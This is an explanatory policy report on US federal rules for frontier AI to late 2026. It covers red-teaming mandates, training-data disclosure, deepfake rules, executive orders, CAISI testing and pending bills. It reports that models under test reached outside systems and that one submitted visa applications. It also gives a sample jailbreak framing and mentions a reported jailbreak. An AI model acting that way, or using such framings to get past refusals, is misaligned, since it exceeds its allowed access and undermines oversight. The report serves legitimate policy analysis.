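# Mandatory red-teaming, training-data disclosure and deepfake rules for frontier AI in US federal policy

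## What are the three proposed requirements, and where do they come from?

US lawmakers and advocates regularly propose three requirements for the most capable AI models: mandatory red-teaming, training-data disclosure and rules on election deepfakes. A red-teaming mandate would make a company attack its own model, or let outsiders attack it, before releasing it. A disclosure rule would make the company tell the public, a regulator or copyright owners what material it used to train the model. Deepfake rules would ban realistic fake recordings of candidates or require labels on them. These rules would apply to campaigns and others who spread the recordings, either in addition to AI companies or instead of them.

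As of early December 2026, no federal statute imposes any of these requirements on the leading developers. The three proposals are often discussed together, but they address different concerns and have different legal bases, and someone could reasonably support one without the others.

### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current models can do. In July 2023, the White House's first agreement with AI companies, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that marked this limit. By April 2026 a better example was Mythos, whose developer, Anthropic, restricted its release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Mythos's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

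Capability is hard to define in a statute, so bills usually use training compute instead, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The common threshold is 10^26 operations. A cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach that total at full speed, and real clusters take longer because they don't sustain full speed. Compute is only a proxy for capability, since an efficient training method can produce a dangerous model below the threshold and a wasteful one can put a harmless model above it.

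Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". For example, a tester might tell a chatbot that she is a novelist who needs a realistic scene in which a chemist makes nerve gas. The model should refuse, and she is looking for wording that gets it to comply.

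A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not anyone is trying to misuse it. An evaluator might give the model fifty programs with known security holes and count how many it finds. An audit examines the company's conduct without testing the model. The auditor might check whether the company ran the fifty-program test it promised in its safety policy, and whether managers acted on the result.

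People often blur these terms. The 2023 White House text, for example, refers to "capability evaluations, including red teaming". The difference matters in practice because a law that requires only an audit can let a developer choose easy tests and then pass the audit just by having run them.

Training data is the material a model learns from, such as newspaper archives, scanned novels and public software code. Disclosing it could mean anything from one sentence about "publicly available web pages" to a list of titles.

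A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video, made or altered by AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not, such as a recording of a governor conceding an election she has not lost. Misinformation is a wider category that includes false content made without AI, such as a text message with the wrong polling hours. A guardrail is any measure that limits harmful output or its spread, such as an image generator's refusal to draw a real senator taking a bribe, or a legal ban on distributing the picture. Provenance marking is information attached to a file or hidden in it, such as a watermark, that shows an AI system produced the file.

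### Where each requirement would act, and against what

A red-teaming mandate would apply to a finished or nearly finished model before its release, and would target very large-scale harm. The main risks named in Order 14110 were that a model could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. Frontier bills call such outcomes catastrophic risks, and the state versions that CSIS compared set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

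Training-data disclosure concerns the record of how a company built its model. Those with a grievance are mostly authors, artists and publishers who suspect that a developer copied their work without permission or payment but cannot find out. A disclosure rule would apply after the copying had happened, but a novelist could use it to find out whether she has a claim.

Deepfake rules act on what people make with a model after its release. A fake recording can deceive voters or misrepresent a candidate, and the person at fault is usually a user or a campaign. A compute threshold suits this problem badly, because someone can fake a voice with a small, freely available program that no frontier bill would cover. It also suits copyright badly, because small models can be trained on pirated books too. Singling out the biggest models makes obvious sense only for catastrophic risk.

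### The 2023 voluntary commitments

The federal history starts on 21 July 2023, when Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments, two of which closely resemble today's proposals.

In commitment 1, the companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases within scope. They promised to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of giving models tools (including control of physical systems), models' ability to copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. In commitment 5, they agreed to develop watermarking or other provenance systems for AI-generated audio and images. The mark would identify the service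 or model that made the content but need not identify the user. This commitment did not cover text, or audio and images that nobody would mistake for reality.

The companies did not commit to disclosing their training data. Commitment 6 required public reports, but only on a model's capabilities, limits, safety evaluations and adversarial test results.

The commitments were also narrower than they sounded. In the July text, the provisions about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than anything on the market, so they didn't apply to a company releasing a rough equal of GPT-4. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared new models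 with the company's own best model. That was a sensible change, since a company behind the leaders might otherwise never have released a covered model. Neither text named an inspector or a penalty. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

### What Executive Order 14110 did and did not compel

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, making part of commitment 1 a legal duty, though less of it than later accounts sometimes suggest.

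The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can supply the national defense. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department argued that manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, missile launchers and intelligence equipment, so the government needed to know how reliable and secure the most advanced models were and what an enemy might do with them. The provision Commerce relied on lets the government ask questions and inspect records, which falls well short of a power to stop a product.

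Under the order, Commerce had to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model above the compute line. The line stood at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, until the department set its own. A company had to report:

- its current and planned training activities, and how it protected them against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) and how the company secured them;
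- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and power as well.

On red-teaming, the order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body inside Commerce, to write guidance on testing. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had nothing to submit. The order set no pass mark and gave no official the power to delay or block a release. In its proposed rule, Commerce promised to treat submissions as confidential, so the public would not see them.

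On deepfakes and training data, Order 14110 assigned work to federal agencies and did not require developers to label videos or publish datasets. The Commerce Department was to report on methods for labeling and detecting synthetic content, then write guidance. The head of the Patent and Trademark Office was to consult the Copyright Office and recommend possible executive action on copyright, including the use of copyrighted works in training.

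The reporting duty did take effect. Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel companies to report safety-test results. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) states that companies had reported red-team results, training plans and large clusters. This is the department's account of its own work, and because the reports are confidential, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether they changed any decision.

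In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reporting quarterly and giving companies 30 days to answer its follow-up questions. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds, and that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It expected compliance to take about 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. Split equally among 15, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for firms of this size. But the estimate covers filling in forms, so it is a poor guide to how much work a duty to test would involve.

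President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting mandate after less than fifteen months. He did so through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), an order that cancelled 78 presidential actions and required his advisers to review what agencies had done under them. Trump's June 2026 order sets up a voluntary review of some models before release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, treats compulsory testing as a question still open for Congress.

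### The federal tools and the agencies that hold them

That history shows why the choice of legal instrument matters almost as much as the content of a rule. A voluntary agreement is quick and needs no vote, but a company can decline to sign. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind a private firm only through powers Congress has already granted, such as those in the Defense Production Act. The next president can also quickly revoke it. An agency rule is harder to undo because the agency normally has to publish a draft and take comments (Commerce allowed 30 days in 2024), but it also needs authority from a statute.

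In procurement, the government sets terms as a customer, and a firm that wants the contract accepts them. Executive Order 14110 took a small step in this direction by directing the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider the coming guidance on labeling synthetic content. Congress needs a statute to create a wholly new duty, attach penalties to it and expressly displace state law (preemption).

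The Commerce Department is the central agency for testing. Its Bureau of Industry and Security ran the 2024 survey. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the federal government and began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI works through agreements with developers, which now include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS.

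The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces rules against deceptive business practices and unfair competition across most of the economy, so it is a natural enforcer for labeling or disclosure rules. Biden's order only "encouraged" the FTC to act on AI because the order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulatory commissions. The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers works and advises on copyright policy. It does not supervise AI developers, although one pending bill would require them to file notices with its head, the Register of Copyrights.

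Authority over election deepfakes is split. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces federal campaign finance law, including the rules on disclaimers in political advertisements. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasters and telephone calls. The FCC therefore has authority over a cloned voice in an automated call, but generally not over the same voice in a video on a social network.

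Congress has passed one statute aimed at deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after notice. It does not address elections. The act is the only enacted law in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe. The bills in the table had all reached Congress by the tracker's August 2026 update, but none had passed either chamber.

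| Requirement | Does a federal statute now impose it? | Main bills as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming or other testing before release | No | FRONTIER Act; Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act |
| Training-data disclosure | No | TRAIN Act; CLEAR Act |
| Election deepfake safeguards | No; the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers sexual images | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act; AI Transparency in Elections Act; FAIR Elections Act; AI Ads Act; AI Labeling Act |

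## What does the federal government already ask of frontier developers?

No statute requires frontier developers to let the government test a model before release, but the government asks them to anyway. These requests stayed voluntary on paper during 2026, but refusing became much riskier, and in June the Commerce Department showed that it could take a model off the market by other means.

### CAISI's testing agreements

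Under a CAISI agreement, a developer gives government testers access to a model before the public can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in early May 2026, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

The tests concentrate on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. According to the newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) runs them under CAISI's supervision, drawing on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. The companies agreed to supply versions of their models with few guardrails or none. These versions let testers see whether a model can write malware that its public version would refuse to write, and so what an attacker would gain by getting past the refusal.

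Little of this work is public. The administration did not disclose the terms of the May agreements when it announced them, and TRAINS had not said which benchmarks it would use. NIST has released a CAISI comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its rivals, covering nine public benchmarks and one internal test. It ranks the models on coding, mathematics and science as well as cybersecurity, so it gives only a rough idea of what a confidential pre-release test involves.

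The agreements are also weak. Third Way, a think tank that wants mandatory vetting, objects that developers can withdraw at any time and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing. Third Way is an advocate, but the arithmetic supports its objection about the budget. Divided among five developers, $15 million comes to $3 million each per year, and only if CAISI spends nothing on its other work.

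Officials had begun to influence who could use a model even before June. In April Anthropic shared a preview of Mythos with 50 organizations to let them find and fix security flaws in their software. When the company proposed adding another 70, the White House objected. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these users and the government.

### The order of 2 June 2026

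Mythos led the administration toward an executive order. Trump was due to sign one in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China, according to an essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical text, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

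Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It was to work roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's hacking ability.
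2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Coverage therefore depends on what a model can do, which avoids the trouble with compute thresholds. But a developer can't determine for itself whether its model is covered, as it could under a compute threshold by counting arithmetic operations. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was useless for hacking but good at designing pathogens wouldn't be covered.

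*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a second essay in Just Security, points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though people often describe it as a waiting period before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. If the government and the developer both wished, the public might never get it.

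Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause, standard in executive orders, provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. A developer whose model the government held back for 60 days therefore could not sue on the ground that the order allows only 30.

### Two models withdrawn, one delayed

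On 12 June, ten days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He directed the company under export-control law to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, probably because a company that sells online accounts cannot quickly check its customers' nationality.

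Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its refusals, apparently prompted the decision, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The decision was not based on a formal test or an agreed danger threshold, and it came after customers had started using the model. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, according to Conner's (2026) Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions*.

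OpenAI was next, announcing GPT-5.6 on 26 June but opening it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said it was acting at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day.

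Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House official told the network that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

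All of this happened before the voluntary framework existed. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed a draft in late July, and that officials later told developers the framework would exclude open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The exclusion is understandable, since a 30-day preview does little for a model that people can copy from the day it appears, but it leaves out the models that no company or government can withdraw later.

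The final framework is seven pages long, dates from 31 July and remains unpublished. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the text, the names of the trusted partners and any record of the legal authority behind the framework. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It withheld the framework itself under the exemptions for classified material, information that other statutes protect and privileged internal documents.

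### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the result is licensing in practice. He concedes that no single step creates a license. But he argues that officials now do what a licensing authority does: they set the standard a model must meet, help decide who gets it first and influence when everyone else does. He also says the action against Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic lost its two best models.

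The dates and Altman's evident displeasure fit this account but don't prove it, because OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway. The record is also limited to one forced withdrawal and one requested delay, both of which ended within three weeks without a permanent refusal. "Licensing" may even be too generous a term for the arrangement, since a licensing agency normally has published criteria, an application process and a decision that the applicant can appeal.

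Developers also have reasons to join besides fear. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the newsletter writer hightechir observes that a company can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, and that helping to choose the trusted partners is a commercial advantage. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the leading developers may like an arrangement they negotiate privately with the White House, because it makes them official partners and leaves out smaller rivals.

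That essay also makes the rule-of-law objection most fully. Suppose the NSA decides that a start-up's new model is covered. The start-up can't read the criteria, which are classified, and it couldn't comment on them because no agency published a draft rule. The order doesn't define "trusted partner," so the start-up doesn't know which customers qualify. If it agrees to a delay that officials requested, it has no formal decision to challenge in court. The essay predicts that judges would quickly block a compulsory permit system that no statute authorizes, which gives an administration a reason to prefer requests.

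Export controls do rest on a statute, but they are also hard to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual public comment requirements and the usual route to judicial review. A company could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that Commerce had gone beyond the statute. Either challenge would probably take longer than the 19 days Anthropic's models were unavailable.

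So much discretion would worry some people under any president. Conner particularly worries about retaliation, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". *Transformer* found it hard to tell whether safety or hostility to the company motivated the June letter. Conner also imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He offers no evidence that anyone has done this, but argues that nobody outside would know if it happened under a secret framework. Critics on the right have related worries. Loesel (2026), of the free-market James Madison Institute, wrote in May that the vetting plan then under discussion was "arguably more intrusive" than the Biden order Trump had revoked.

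Defenders can reply that the danger is real and that ordinary procedure is slow. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and Trump signed his order on 2 June, whereas the reporting rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024 still wasn't final four months later, when Trump revoked the order behind it. Secrecy also has a purpose, because publishing a hacking benchmark would reveal to foreign governments which abilities American officials fear most and let developers train their models to score just below the line. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that treating AI as a security matter is reasonable when the risks are real, but he wants the resulting power shared among civilian agencies, Congress and outside bodies. The essay on the withdrawn May draft praises the classified benchmark as a sound basis for reviewing models, and its only criticism is that the review isn't binding. Conner concedes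 that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

These replies are convincing about keeping the benchmark's questions secret and about a temporary order in an emergency. They don't explain nearly as well why the public can't read the framework's general terms, which the largest developers have already seen, or learn what legal authority the government thinks it has. The need for speed also doesn't rule out a court hearing after the emergency order takes effect.

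### The September Accord

By September the government was asking developers for a more public agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments during testing. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign.

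The Accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
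- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Most of this is auditing, in which the outsider judges controls that each company writes for itself. The Accord does not require anyone to test a model by attacking it before release.

The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model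 safety’*). A company could therefore meet every December deadline before its auditor has examined anything.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that Congress or an agency might eventually turn its terms into law, and several bills would write testing into statute. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

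If a company falsely told the public that it had hired an auditor, the FTC could try to penalize it indirectly by treating the statement as a deceptive business practice. A company that openly missed the deadline would not face this penalty, because it would have made no false statement. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force.

Developers also face pressure from the government's general power over them, which the June letter made clear. In October the task force told developers to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their models, after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the instruction as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI companies. It came with a warning that "failure to take responsibility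 will not be tolerated", quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### Training data and election deepfakes

None of these measures deals with training data or election deepfakes. Order 14409 mentions intellectual property twice, once about protecting it from theft by foreign adversaries and once about the government's duty to protect developers' intellectual property while it has their models. Neither passage helps writers who suspect that a company trained a model on their books.

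The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize crimes in which people use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit other crimes during a break-in. The statutes it lists include those on identity fraud and wire fraud, but the instruction doesn't cover someone who fakes a candidate's voice on a laptop at home without breaking into or damaging a computer.

The Accord's four layers cover how models behave and whether companies control them, but don't require companies to disclose training data or label model output. The framework is secret, so it could in theory contain more, but the order called only for a process covering hacking ability and early access. Some states have passed laws on both subjects, although a December 2025 executive order directs federal officials to challenge state AI laws.

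## What would a federal testing mandate require?

Several bills in Congress would turn the government's requests to frontier developers into legal duties, but they differ in what they would require. One would make developers publish their own risk assessments and hire outsiders to judge their safety measures. Others would make them wait for federal approval before releasing a model, or put government testers inside the company.

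The House side of this effort began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards. In July the two sponsors took out the part about frontier models and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the new bill "a visibility bill at heart", though one backed by strong enforcement.

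The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also left out the June draft's funding authorization for CAISI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), that draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which now gets $15 million. The FRONTIER Act creates a new office to write rules, license assessors and read incident reports, but the only fees it collects from developers pay for a registry.

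### The bills side by side

The table compares five proposals. Three were new or newly revised in early December 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three House members. The columns for these three rely mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and a dash marks a point its comparison leaves open. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private assessor with a government license.

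| | FRONTIER Act (July) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; more duties for bigger companies | Advanced models | Advanced models | Frontier models | Advanced AI systems |
| What is examined | The company's safety framework and how well it reduces catastrophic risk | Advanced models, with no binding federal standard | Each model, before approval | Each model, against federal safety standards | Each system, for dangers such as weapons use and self-replication |
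| Who examines it | The developer, an outside auditor and, for the biggest companies, an IVO | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the company | An Energy Department program, with some outside evaluators |
| When | Risk report by the day of release; IVO report at least every six months | — | Before release | Before internal use and before release | Before deployment |
| Who sees the results | The Commerce Department; the public, with redactions | — | — | — | The developer and the Energy Department |
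| Can the government block a release? | Yes, by temporary emergency order | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes | Yes, if the developer refuses to take part |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | — | — | Civil penalties; liability for harm to third parties | At least $1 million a day |

Only the last three bills would require an outside examination of a model before a company could release it. The July FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model on its own judgment unless the government stepped in.

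### Which companies the July FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers), so a company can't stay under the line by dividing the work into stages. Duties then increase with the company's size, measured together with its affiliates over the previous 36 months:

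- A frontier developer is any company that has trained such a model or begun to. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has.
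- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain an IVO.

A company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion but earned only $40 million, because it kept its best models for its own research, would therefore be in the lowest tier. It would need no framework, auditor or IVO, even though the bill treats internal use as a source of catastrophic risk.

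A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let someone build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### Does it require red-teaming?

The July bill does not explicitly require red-teaming. The word appears once in the House text, in the clause that limits what states may require of developers.

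A large developer's framework must instead explain how the company sets its risk thresholds, assesses whether each model has a capability that crosses them, and uses a third party to check. It must also explain how the company decides whether to release the model or use it internally. The company chooses the thresholds and the tests. The text of the bill appears to allow, for example, a capability evaluation in which the company asks a model 200 questions about making a pathogen and counts the useful answers, without anyone trying to trick the model into answering questions it normally refuses.

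Federal rules could fill some of this gap. The under secretary has 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and could try to include red-teaming among them. But the sponsors' own *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, calls this rulemaking authority "narrow", and a developer challenging the requirement in court would surely cite that word. An IVO could also include red-teaming in the methods it submits with its license application.

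The bill requires developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, which stayed confidential under Biden's 2023 order. Before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model, a developer must post a report listing each assessment it made under its framework, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and send the government an unredacted copy. The bill also prohibits knowingly false statements.

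The reporting requirement is weakest for smaller developers. The report must cover assessments made under a framework, but only large developers must have a framework. A smaller company could apparently comply by publishing the model's languages, intended uses, restrictions and a contact address, without any risk results. Biden's order had a similar gap.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. The term covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises the risk. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

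The bill doesn't define loss of control, though a model that hacked its way out of a test environment would probably qualify. It also sets no standard for containing models. In August one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add containment language after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

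A developer that breaks these rules would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. The US attorney general could sue for the fine, and so could a state attorney general who had signed up to receive the incident reports.

### What the independent assessors would do

An annual audit under the bill asks whether a company followed its framework. The IVO has a harder job, which is to decide whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. It gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its review covers models the company uses only internally. The process runs as follows:

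1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, listing weaknesses and recommending fixes.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the findings and the opinion to the department. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

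The reviewer therefore continues to monitor a model after its release. If the IVO concludes, between reports, that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a result.

A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is sensible but very hard to apply. Suppose a model would speed up drug research but also raise the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic by one in 100,000. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether it passes, because the bill gives no method for weighing the benefit against the risk. Each IVO proposes its own methods and benchmarks, and the under secretary approves them when granting the license.

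The bill also leaves unclear what happens when a company rejects the IVO's advice. It would fine a very large developer for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a deadline or misleading the government, but it lists no fine for replying that the developer disagrees and will make no changes. The under secretary's rules must address when corrective action is mandatory, which might resolve this. Otherwise, the pressure to follow the advice would come from publication and the government's emergency power.

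The requirement to have an IVO would not take effect quickly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. The biggest developers would then have a year to get an IVO, starting when the first one with room for a client is licensed. They might not need one until mid-2028, and the first report could arrive six months after that. The report due with each new model and the emergency power would not be subject to this delay.

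### Emergency orders

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover frontier developers of every size.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The company must first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to allow it. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

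Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on 1 June. The company would have until 11 June to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on 11 July, and the provisional order would lapse on 16 July unless the secretary had made it final. Courts could review the order before it became final only on constitutional grounds. The company could therefore lose about 40 days before a judge looked at the evidence, twice as long as Anthropic's models were unavailable in June 2026.

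The company would still be better placed than Anthropic was. The secretary would have to show the company the information behind the order, carry the burden of proof at the hearing and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. The statute would also set the grounds for an order in advance.

The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a direct but partial response to the June episode, because officials could apparently still use export controls if they gave another reason, such as foreigners' access to a hacking tool that fell short of the catastrophic threshold.

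### The stricter proposals

According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The bill still relies on IVOs but no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three December bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

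Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which IVOs assess models and developers need approval before release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing the administration's current approach. The bill would still make a large legal difference, because it would outlaw releasing a model over the government's objection, which is now lawful unless an export control or other order prevents it. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

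The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, in Hashim and colleagues' judgment. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It differs from the others in four ways:

- Government employees would do the testing themselves, from inside the company.
- They would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release.
- Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
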